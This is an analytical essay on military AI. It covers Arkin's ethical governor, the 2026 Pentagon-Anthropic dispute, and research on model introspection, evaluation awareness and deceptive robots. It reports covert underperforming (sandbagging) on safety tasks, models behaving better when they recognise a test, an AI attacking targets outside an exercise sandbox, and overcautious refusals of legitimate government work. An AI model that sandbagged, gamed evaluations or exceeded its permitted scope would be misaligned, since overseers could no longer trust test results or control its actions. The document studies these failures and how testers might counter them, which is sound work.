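A later paper, *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021), argued that robots which understand language must be able to reject commands that could harm people. It separated the question of when to refuse from that of how to phrase the refusal. The phrasing can affect what an officer does next. An officer told "I can't identify the target" may send a better image, while one told "this strike is wrong" may argue or override the refusal.

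### Arkin's governor and its simulated guilt

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, worked on refusal in weapons themselves, and the US Army Research Office paid for it. Arkin's "ethical governor" stands between a robot's control software and its weapons. Like the governor on a steam engine, it doesn't run the machine but keeps it within limits. In Arkin's formal description, the permitted actions are

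P(ethical) = {ρ in P(lethal) : ρ satisfies every constraint c₁, c₂, … cₙ}

P(lethal) is the set of all lethal actions the control software can produce, and ρ is any one of them. The constraints come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may shoot. Suppose the software proposes to fire on a truck parked 30 metres from a clinic, and one constraint forbids damage to medical buildings. The governor checks the expected blast radius and blocks the shot if the blast would damage the clinic.

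The governor needs little self-knowledge, because it compares a proposed action with a list of rules. It also depends entirely on what the robot perceives. If the robot mistakes a bus for a military truck, the attack satisfies every constraint and the governor allows it. A governor that also required the robot's estimate of its own competence to meet a minimum would block some of these attacks, but only when the estimate reflected the uncertainty in the identification.

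The second component deals with mistakes the governor allowed. *An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) describes a prototype that uses simulated guilt to change a robot's behaviour during a mission. The guilt is a number. According to Barker's *Robotic Guilt*, it rises when a weapon causes more destruction than the robot expected. It can also rise when the robot breaks a constraint or a person criticises it. When the number passes a threshold, the robot loses access to some of its weapons, and it loses more at higher thresholds.

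Suppose a drone predicts that a bomb will damage one building, but the bomb damages four. Its guilt score goes from 0 to 3, which is above the threshold of 2 for its heaviest bombs, so it can no longer drop them. On the next strike, a small missile damages three buildings instead of one. The score reaches 5, and the drone can no longer fire its missiles either. It can still fly and observe, but a person has to review what happened before the drone can attack again.

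The adaptor therefore has a self-model in a way that the governor doesn't. The score summarises how reliable the robot's predictions of damage have been, and the robot uses it to decide what it may do. "Guilt" is probably not a good name for the score, because the score implies no feeling and the robot would behave identically if an engineer called it a count of underestimates.

The adaptor has three serious gaps as a safeguard. It responds only after the harm is done. It also needs a damage report, which may take hours to arrive, and an enemy could disarm the drone by exaggerating the damage. Finally, if the guilt score depends only on the gap between expected and actual destruction, it does not rise when a drone destroys a village as expected. Arkin's design relies on the governor to prevent that attack.

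The adaptor also blocks orders without checking whether they are lawful, so a drone that has lost its missiles after a bad strike can't carry out a lawful strike either. That may be sensible, since two large underestimates in a row suggest that something is wrong with the drone's model of its weapons, but a unit under attack would be left without the drone's missiles.

In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) presented the governor and adaptor alongside work on trust and on robots that deceive. They suggested that care robots for the elderly and for children need similar safeguards. Neither the governor nor the adaptor appears to have entered military service.

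### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Arkin's constraints came from laws and orders that the armed forces already accepted, whereas a commercial language model comes with behaviour its developer trained into it. In 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought Anthropic in court over the company's model Claude. The dispute is the closest thing yet to a test of whether a military will accept a model with built-in values.

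American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its contract terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all such limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

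The Pentagon argues that the government, rather than its suppliers, should decide how the armed forces use AI. Congress and the courts determine what is lawful, and within those limits the president and the defence secretary answer for how the armed forces fight. A company doesn't answer to the voters who bear the consequences. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. There would be no time for that call with a missile two minutes away. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues more generally that a military can't plan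 around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

Anthropic's argument was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that the company didn't consider Claude safe for either use, given how it had trained and tested the model. Anthropic believed that Claude couldn't yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare dependably and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that existing law didn't account for what AI makes possible, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. Amodei wrote that Anthropic based its proposals on knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not on doubts about the department's expertise. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

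These arguments are partly about different questions. Tests could show whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon could accept that it isn't and still insist on making that judgement itself. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict the company's "deeply held values", an objection that would have remained even if a more reliable Claude had resolved the concern about reliability.

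### Contract limits and trained behaviour

Claude did not help enforce the contract limits, which were promises between people. The court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the department asked the model to do. The software would have kept working even if an officer had broken the terms.

Michael's complaint about Claude's "constitution, its soul" concerned the model's training rather than the contract. Anthropic uses the word "constitution" for a document that describes how Claude should behave and why, and it trains the model to follow that document. A contract doesn't change trained behaviour, so Claude might still have declined some lawful tasks if Anthropic had signed the "all lawful uses" clause. A supplier could also sell a model that never refuses an order but tightly restrict its use by contract.

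In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The example shows that trained caution can obstruct legitimate government work, presumably because questions about dangerous diseases resemble questions from someone who wants to spread them. It is weaker evidence about Claude Gov, because Anthropic had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance, apart from the argument over contract limits.

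Michael's third concern in the memorandum justifying the Pentagon's action was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Such sabotage by a supplier would require neither a contract term nor a model with values. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it couldn't access a deployed model and that changing one meant training a complete replacement. The department and its cloud providers would test the replacement before using it. By August the government had largely abandoned this argument, and it conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

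That concession matters for the complaint about the constitution because every commercial language model has trained tendencies, including a tendency to comply, and someone chose the training that produced them. The Pentagon can ask for different values or for the right to choose them, but it can't buy a language model without values.

It is also unclear whether Claude's refusals depend on a self-model. The model could decline a request because it is worded like requests that its training discouraged, without representing what kind of system it is. But a constitution describes a character, so training on it could plausibly produce a model that uses such a description to predict its own conduct. None of the court proceedings tested this, and a military buyer would mostly care about the refusals, whatever their cause.

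### What the courts decided

On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. US law provides that label for suppliers that might expose military systems to sabotage or spying. The department then applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

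Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures in March after finding that Anthropic was likely to win. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with military supply during a war.

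On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the supply chain law. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude, which was hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government would probably appeal.

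The Washington court reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a national security risk. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao had called it a "fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

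Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected it to agree, but the court had not decided by 20 November. Meanwhile, the September ruling leaves the second designation in force, so the military and its contractors still can't use Claude.

Neither ruling settles whether an armed force should accept a model with values of its own. Lin decided that the government had retaliated, and noted that nobody disputed the department's right to choose another supplier. The September ruling comes closer, because the majority treated Claude's trained restrictions as part of the risk. But the judges were deciding whether the law allowed Hegseth to reach that conclusion, and they left it to the president and the defence secretary to weigh the risks.

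The Pentagon's purchases are a better guide to what it wants. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that 90 per cent of the department's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the early use of "military-tuned" models from leading developers. That phrase could mean that the tuning removed refusals, added military knowledge or did both. It suggests that the department wants to influence how its models are trained to behave, as well as the terms of its contracts.

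### Refusals that nobody sees

A system ordered to comply despite its objections may do poor work instead of openly refusing. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) found that one of the company's models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and linked this to the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. The company's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

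If a model in a headquarters did poor work instead of refusing, an officer who asked for three strike plans might receive three weak ones and conclude that the target was difficult. If the model refused openly, the officer would know to ask another model or a person. A buyer who demands a model that never refuses should test the quality of its work on tasks it might once have refused, since training a model not to say no may not remove whatever made it refuse.

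### When refusal helps and when it harms

Soldiers must generally obey orders, but they must refuse one that is clearly unlawful, such as an order to shoot prisoners. This duty protects civilians from individual commanders. It also protects a country from its own government, because a leader who wants troops to fire on protesters needs thousands of people to cooperate. Amodei's January 2026 essay called for firm limits on military and surveillance uses of AI, to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". An army of machines that carried out any authenticated order would remove one of the older obstacles to totalitarianism, the need for soldiers' cooperation.

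However, a machine often lacks the information to judge whether an order is lawful. A strike on a school building is normally a crime, but it may be lawful if enemy troops have moved in and the children have left. The commander may know this from a secret source that the drone's software can't consult. A drone that refuses because it recognises a school would then protect an enemy command post. If the enemy learned what triggers a refusal, it would put command posts in schools more often.

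Refusal can be given a rough arithmetic. Let h be the harm from carrying out an unlawful order, c the cost of refusing a lawful one, and p the probability that the order is unlawful. Refusing does less expected harm when

p > c / (c + h)

Suppose h is 20. For a strike on a parked truck that will still be there tomorrow, c might be 1, so the drone should refuse if the chance that the order is unlawful exceeds about 5 per cent. For a gun that defends a ship against an incoming missile, c might be 50, and the threshold rises to about 71 per cent. A single level of caution can't suit both cases, which is a good reason to distrust a general-purpose model's refusals when it is used in a weapon.

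Somebody has to choose h and c. A company that trains a model to be cautious chooses them for every later user, usually without stating any numbers. The Pentagon is right that this is a public decision. But if a government sets h close to zero, the machine will almost never refuse, and the people most at risk may have no say in that choice.

If 50 soldiers receive the same doubtful order, some may refuse and others obey, and the disagreement warns the commander. But 50 drones with the same software will probably all do the same thing, so one error in their training could stop an entire lawful attack or allow an unlawful one to go ahead without any objection.

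An override makes mistaken refusals less harmful. The drone declines the order, reports why, and proceeds if a person confirms the order. This fits Directive 3000.09, which requires a weapon that can't keep within its limits to stop or ask for operator input. But if the officer who gave an unlawful order also holds the override, the refusal offers little protection beyond a delay and a record. Giving the override to a second officer or a military lawyer would restore much of the protection but add a few minutes. A strike on a parked truck can usually wait that long, but a ship's defences can't, and a drone with no radio link can't request confirmation.

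## Testing a system that can recognise a test

An armed force that wants to know when a model will refuse an order, or do poor work instead of refusing, has to test it and assume that it will behave the same way in the field. That assumption fails if the model can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in each. To reason its way to behaving differently, a language model needs some facts about itself, such as that it is an AI system and that people test such systems.

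### How a language model learns about itself

Most of what a language model can report about itself comes from text. Its training data describe chatbots and how companies test them, its developer trains it to give its name and maker, and the instructions at the start of a conversation may add the date and the tools it can use. None of this requires introspection as *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) defines it. Under that definition, a model knows a fact by introspection only if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data, does not. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" probably fails this test, because the training data or the instructions would contain it. "I am bad at three-digit multiplication" could pass only if nobody had given the model feedback on its answers.

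In their experiment, the researchers asked models about their own hypothetical behaviour, for example whether they would continue a given series with an even or an odd number. They first fine-tuned a model (trained it further on new examples) to answer such questions about itself, then fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model's self-knowledge came only from these examples, the second should have predicted its behaviour just as well. But Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was the generally stronger model. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions followed the new behaviour, even though this training included no questions about the model itself.

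The ability was limited. After 30,000 training examples, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, up from 32.6 per cent, and models failed when the answer depended on a long output such as a story. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) suggests another explanation. Two models with different training may differ in how easily they learn to predict a given kind of output, so a model could be better than another at predicting its own outputs without introspecting. The models also did little better than guessing the most common answer until they had special training, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary models introspect.

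Betley and colleagues (2025) found that their models could describe their own tendencies, which is closer to what a military buyer would want to know. When asked about itself, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code could answer, "The code I write is insecure". A buyer could use such questions to look for tendencies that a supplier had trained into a model, deliberately or not. An admission would be a good reason to investigate, but a denial would mean little, because a model may not be able to describe all of its habits.

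### Detecting planted concepts

A more direct experiment alters a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes text. For *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told models that someone might inject a "thought" into their activations. Lindsey added the pattern for a particular concept in some trials but not in others, and observed their answers. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and correctly linked it to text in capital letters. It reported the injection immediately, before the concept had visibly affected its answer, so it can't have inferred the injection from its own words. But Lindsey cautioned that some of its description, such as calling the thought "overly intense", may have been embellishment.

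According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, with almost no false alarms. A fault detector with that record would miss about four in five faults, but an engineer could usually trust its alarms.

Other researchers have since found the effect in models whose internals anyone can inspect. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that an injection shifted the probabilities of these models' possible answers, even though the answer they gave was usually a denial. Rivera and Africa (2026), cited in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, used a small amount of fine-tuning to raise detection to as much as 95.5 per cent, and the trained models named the injected concept 71.2 per cent of the time.

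Critics question what the models are detecting. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) reproduced the result and investigated whether a planted concept just makes the model's text look improbable, so that the model infers that something is wrong. Their title calls the introspection "content-agnostic". *Latent Introspection* describes a similar criticism, that models which pass the test can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matching change to their input. If these criticisms are right, the models have much less self-knowledge than the example with capital letters suggests, and what they detect is like the residual in a damaged vehicle's body model, which shows that something is wrong but not what.

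Together, the experiments show that some language models have a little access to their own internal states, that this access is unreliable without training, and that the models may partly invent their accounts of it. A model needs much less of this access to recognise a test, because most of the clues are in the text.

### How well models recognise tests

In 2024, while searching a long document for a planted sentence, Claude 3 Opus remarked that someone might have inserted the sentence to check whether it was paying attention. By October 2025 such remarks were common enough to make the news. Nolan (2025) reported in *'I think you're testing me'* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

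Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests in 2025. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which were which. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall, which *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes was below a simple human baseline. On agentic transcripts, in which a model carries out a task with tools, the best score was 0.95.

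*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and tests. Its 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families did best. The paper also found two faults in the earlier method. First, Needham and colleagues had chosen five questions that worked well on one model and put them to all the others, which understated some models' ability by up to 0.08. Second, the scores depended partly on which model had written the real-use transcripts. Every judge found one Claude model's conversations the most natural, so some of the apparent skill at detecting tests was a reaction to writing style.

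Models can also rely on format to recognise a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 smaller open models, and 24 beat chance at telling tests from real use in chat transcripts. The researchers then used prompts in which tests could look like casual chat and real requests could look like benchmark questions. One model's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, about the level of guessing, because it had been relying on the format of the questions. This weakens the claim that the model understood its situation, but a system can behave differently under test without that understanding. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, had software that recognised the conditions of an emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted.

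These studies ask the model whether it is looking at a test. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly. Counting how often models mention a test unprompted gives a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. The gap between the two can be wide. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau gave six open models questions from an honesty test. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign that it suspected a test, although all six models' internal activations distinguished tests from ordinary chats. The prompts that looked most test-like in the activations were generally not the ones that led the models to mention a test.

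### What developers reported in late 2026

Developers now report evaluation awareness in system cards, the documents they publish on a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, includes results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested the model for deception and sabotage. In 50.6 per cent of samples at maximum reasoning effort, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. At a slightly lower setting the figure was 41.1 per cent, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo found little misbehaviour but concluded that this was not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because the model showed so much evaluation awareness and testing lasted only three days.

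OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. It reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Mowshowitz concluded that, unless OpenAI changes course, people should assume future Astra models always recognise a test. A comparison between two models can't establish that future ones always will, but it is sensible for testers to assume so, because wrongly assuming that a model can't recognise a test is the more dangerous mistake.

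Not every model shows the same pattern. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam mentioned tests during safety evaluations and when answering ordinary users' prompts. The rates were similar except in one evaluation, which used attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. The report adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

At least one outside evaluator has declined to judge whether a leading model was aligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites this case from a 2026 Anthropic document. A weapons approval board would find such a refusal awkward, because it has to decide whether to approve a system even if the testers can't tell it much.

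### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. The danger arises only if recognition changes the model's behaviour, and there is some evidence that it can. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes a study of covert actions, meaning those a model takes secretly against its instructions. The study found that reasoning about being evaluated could reduce such actions and that removing this reasoning could increase them, which means the test made the model look better than it was.

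Nayan and colleagues measured a similar effect by changing how they introduced harmful requests. On average, 35 open models complied with 18.0 per cent of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2 per cent when the request warned that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2 per cent when it stated that the situation was real. These models were more careful when their answer seemed to matter, whether to a grader or in the world. Some were less careful when told that the situation was hypothetical, which raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. Only 21 of the 140 individual effects were statistically significant.

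Recognising a trial may therefore bias its results in either direction. A model may behave better than it would in use if it treats the trial as an examination, or worse if it treats it as a game.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into this problem with GPT-6 Astra. During difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out the internet more clearly. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the network might be simulated, which it was. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that nobody would be hurt, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do on a real network. But AISI also cited real security incidents in which other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings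 as simulated before exceeding their instructions.

For a weapon, mistaking real use for a test is worse than the reverse. A headquarters might run 200 exercises for each real crisis. Even if a message contains a detail ten times as likely to appear in a real crisis as in an exercise, the odds are still 20 to 1 that the message comes from an exercise. A model that reasoned this way would draw a sound conclusion from its experience and still mistake the real crisis for an exercise.

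### What recognition does to weapons approval

An artillery shell factory can test-fire 300 shells from a batch and draw conclusions about the rest, because a shell behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Officials who approve weapons rely on the same inference when they count a system's faults in trials and estimate how often it will go wrong in the field.

Suppose a system that suggests targets has a fault, such as ignoring a report that civilians have entered the area, that appears in 5 per cent of real uses. In 300 trials, testers should see the fault about 15 times. But if the system recognises 80 per cent of the trials as trials and always behaves well in those, the fault can appear only in the other 60, and testers should see it about 3 times.

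The testers have no reason to doubt this result. Three faults in 300 trials is a rate of 1 per cent, and standard statistics give them 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 2.6 per cent. The true rate is nearly twice that. If the approval standard allows up to six faults in 300 trials, this system will pass about 97 times in 100, whereas it would pass less than once in 100 if it couldn't recognise trials. Running 3,000 trials wouldn't help, because the testers would see about 30 faults and become more confident in the wrong figure.

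The general rule is

observed fault rate = f × (1 − r × s)

Here f is the fault rate in real use, r is the share of trials the system recognises, and s is the share of faults it avoids in the trials it recognises. If f is 5 per cent, the results of 300 trials depend on r and s as follows.

| Trials recognised (r) | Faults avoided in those trials (s) | Expected faults in 300 trials |
|---|---|---|
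| None | Not applicable | 15 |
| 80% | None | 15 |
| 80% | Half | 9 |
| 80% | All | 3 |
| 20% | All | 12 |

Recognition does no harm if the system behaves the same anyway, as in the second row. The last row shows that making trials harder to recognise removes most of the bias even if the system's character doesn't change.

Discarding every trial in which the system mentions a test only partly corrects the result. Suppose the system recognises 240 of the 300 trials but mentions this in only 120. The testers discard those 120 and count 3 faults in the remaining 180, a rate of 1.7 per cent. This is closer to the true rate than the uncorrected 1 per cent, but still only a third of it, because half of the recognised trials remain in the sample. OpenAI made a similar comparison for GPT-6 Astra. The model received 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, and about 57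 per cent fewer in cases where neither model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation. This suggests that expressed awareness of being tested doesn't explain the improvement, but unexpressed awareness could still have contributed.

None of this applies to most weapons in service. The adaptive controllers in DARPA's LINC programme, for example, have no means of representing a test. Such a controller could treat a trial differently only if someone programmed it to, as Volkswagen's engineers did. It may still do better on the test range than elsewhere because its engineers tuned it to the range, but that is ordinary distribution shift, which testers know how to look for by changing the course. The risk applies mainly to systems built on large language models, which are currently used to plan, advise and suggest targets.

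### Making a trial harder to recognise

An AI system can recognise a military trial in many ways. If it receives its own position, it can tell a desert range in New Mexico from a front line. Armed forces also label exercise messages so that nobody mistakes a simulated attack for a real one. Removing the labels would make the trial more realistic for the system but would endanger others on the network. Testers can avoid this danger by running the system on an isolated network, where unlabelled messages can't reach anyone who might act on them.

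Recorded missions are a good source of realistic test material. OpenAI did something similar with 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each conversation up to the last turn, had GPT-6 Astra write the next turn, and used another model to imitate the software tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of these cases, far below Apollo's figures, although the tasks were too different for an exact comparison. The rate was 0.76 per cent in the original conversations, which came from several models, so the imitation wasn't perfect. When OpenAI asked a model to pick out the genuine version of each task, the model chose the imitation 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected for a perfect imitation.

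Testers could replay the record of a mission in the same way, up to the moment when the system had to recommend a strike. This works best for a single decision, because the enemy's reaction would depend on what the system recommended. The record would then no longer apply, and testers would have to simulate the rest.

Some situations are suspicious however well testers imitate them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes awareness of a test that comes from the environment, such as an implausible file name, from awareness that comes from the task itself. Testers can correct a file name, but many of the risks they care about arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to AI models. A well-informed model could therefore reasonably suspect a test as soon as it reads the request. A military system could suspect a request to plan the defence of a capital city for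 the same reason, since it has to be tested on such requests before a war, when no real ones exist.

Armed forces could also measure how easily a system can recognise each test. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a score for this alongside the test's results, and their software can be adapted to new tests. An approval board could require the score from suppliers without changing how it counts faults. Testers could also examine the model's internals. In several studies that Li and colleagues cite, researchers altered the activations associated with being tested, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. If a system's fault rate rises from 1 to 4 per cent when testers weaken those activations, they have good reason to distrust the first figure. However, a supplier may not grant the access this requires, and the government argued in the Anthropic case that such models are too opaque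 to inspect. An inspector verifying a treaty would probably have even less access.

The last check is use in the field. If trials suggested a fault rate of 1 per cent and the true rate is 5 per cent, the first 100 real uses should produce about five faults instead of one. If the trials had been right, five or more faults would occur by chance less than once in 200 times, so the discrepancy would show up quickly if someone recorded the faults and compared the figures. This may be an acceptable way to discover the true rate for software that drafts supply orders, but if the software selects targets, each of those five faults could be a strike on the wrong people. When targeting software is first used, a person should therefore decide independently, and the software's suggestion should only be recorded.

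### Competence without situational awareness

Armed forces have good reasons to want a system that estimates its own competence, but little reason to want it to recognise tests. How engineers build the system largely determines whether it can do the first without the second.

In a narrow system, it is easy to separate the ability to assess performance from the ability to recognise a test. The software that BAE Systems built for DARPA sat outside the network it assessed, and an estimator like that needs no information about who built the system or why it is running. Engineers can strengthen the separation by limiting the estimator's inputs. If a drone's estimator receives only the camera image and the weather, but not the date, the position or the text of any message, it has few clues to whether the flight is an exercise. Engineers can also send its output only to the operator's screen and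 to a fixed rule about when to hold fire.

Some overlap remains even then. A useful competence estimate falls in unfamiliar conditions, and a test range may be unfamiliar. If the estimate is 92 per cent over real roads and 70 per cent over a range with plywood trucks, it is evidence of whether the system is in a trial. That does no harm while the estimate is only displayed on a screen, but it could if a larger model received the estimate as an input and learned to behave differently when it was low.

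A language model is harder to divide, because the same network reads the request, assesses its own ability and chooses the answer. Binder and colleagues warned that a model might introspect on the scope of its knowledge to infer how people are evaluating or using it. Introspection could also give a model a clue that it is being trained rather than used. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites Fornasiere and colleagues' finding that language models recognise dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network and that engineers normally use only during training.

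There is little evidence, however, that training in self-assessment produces evaluation awareness. The developers of the Olmo models have published versions from each stage of training. These models already distinguished internally between tests and ordinary conversation before they learned to follow instructions, and the distinction became clearer once they did. Nayan and colleagues also found that instruction training made more difference than model size, and that reasoning modes made no reliable difference. When Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, the skill did not carry over to related tasks that involved self-awareness or coordination with copies of themselves.

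A supplier could probably train a language model to give better competence estimates without making it much better at recognising tests. Leaving out this training wouldn't remove the model's ability to recognise tests, which comes mostly from general training on text about AI systems and how people test them. A buyer who needs a language model for other reasons therefore gains little safety by refusing competence estimates. If the buyer needs only the estimates, a small separate program would be better. Anyone could check whether the competence training makes a model better at recognising tests by running a benchmark such as *EvalDetectBench* on the same model before and after it.

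## Deceiving the enemy and deceiving one's own side

A system that behaves better in trials than in the field misleads its own side, whether or not anyone intended it to. Armed forces also want some machines that mislead the enemy on purpose. The laws of war allow ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false radio traffic, but not perfidy, such as faking a surrender in order to attack. By 1988 the US Army had a field manual called *Battlefield Deception*, which Arkin's *Moral Emotions for Robots* cites.

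Arkin, who designed the ethical governor to block unlawful attacks, also worked with Alan Wagner on robots that deceive. The US Navy's Office of Naval Research supported a first paper on when a robot should deceive (Wagner and Arkin, 2009) and the fuller *Acting Deceptively* (Wagner and Arkin, 2011).

### Robots that lay false trails

The running example in Wagner and Arkin's 2011 paper is a valuable robot on a military base that enemy soldiers are about to overrun. The robot has to hide, and it can leave tracks that lead somewhere else. They define deception as a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. They took the definition from biology, so it requires no intention to deceive and covers a grasshopper that looks like moss.

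The software first decides whether to deceive at all. It starts from a model of the robot and a model of the other party, each of which lists the available actions and what they are worth. From these it builds a table of what each side gains or loses from every combination of actions, and scores the table on two scales. Interdependence, α, measures how much the robot's result depends on what the other party does. Correspondence, β, is −1 in a pure contest and +1 when both sides want the same thing. In the paper's examples, the robot deceives only if

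α > 0.49 and β < −0.33

A pure contest passes the test with scores of 0.5 and −1, while full cooperation fails with 0.5 and +1. The designer sets the thresholds, and raising the first only slightly, to 0.51, would rule out deception even in a pure contest. Out of 1,000 randomly generated situations, 191 passed. A simulated robot that deceived in those cases did significantly better overall than one that never deceived.

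The software then selects a deception. Suppose the robot hides in the left of three corridors. A soldier who searches there gains 10 points, and one who searches elsewhere loses 10. The software subtracts 20 from the left corridor and adds 20 to the others, which gives the false table the soldier is meant to believe. It predicts what the soldier would conclude from each false signal the robot could make, and picks the signal that comes closest to producing that table. In one worked example, false heat, sound and tracks on the right would make the soldier 93 per cent confident that the robot was in the right corridor.

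Wagner and Arkin tested this in simulated games of hide-and-seek against searchers with different combinations of infrared, hearing and vision. The hider could ask up to three questions about a searcher's sensors. It escaped 78 per cent of the time when it asked none, and 95 per cent when it asked all three. A searcher that chose a corridor at random would miss the hider 67 per cent of the time, so the false signals helped only modestly when the hider had not asked about the searcher's sensors.

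The trials with real robots used two small wheeled machines and coloured markers on the routes to three hiding places. The hider first drove to each place ten times and recorded which markers it knocked over. To lay a false trail, it set off toward one place, knocked over the marker it associated with that route, and then turned away to hide somewhere else.

The hider escaped in 15 of 20 trials, but it would do at least that well about 30 per cent of the time against a searcher that guessed. The 13 trials in which the hider knocked over the intended markers are better evidence that the method works. It escaped in all 13, which would happen by luck about once in 200 times. All five failures followed driving errors, in which the robot missed its marker or hit one that gave away its real position.

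### What a self-model adds to a deceiver

IEEE Spectrum's *Robots Learn Deceptive Behaviors from Squirrels* points out that fooling someone requires imagining how they will interpret your actions. To do this, a machine needs a model of the observer and a model of how its own behaviour looks from outside. In the robot trials, the hider's self-model was its record of fallen markers. It had always knocked over the red marker on practice drives to the centre, so a searcher that knew how such robots drive would see a fallen red marker as a sign that the hider had gone there.

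If only the red marker of the three had fallen, the hider's own figures put the probability of the centre at about 85 per cent. The searcher's figures, from its own practice drives, put it at 94 per cent. The two records differed in detail, since the searcher had hit the red marker on only half its trips to the centre, but both pointed to the centre, so the hider could predict what the searcher would believe.

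A military drone could use the same kind of self-model. If it can predict how its heat and radio emissions look to an air-defence crew, it can work out when the crew will notice it, or transmit signals that make it look like a larger aircraft.

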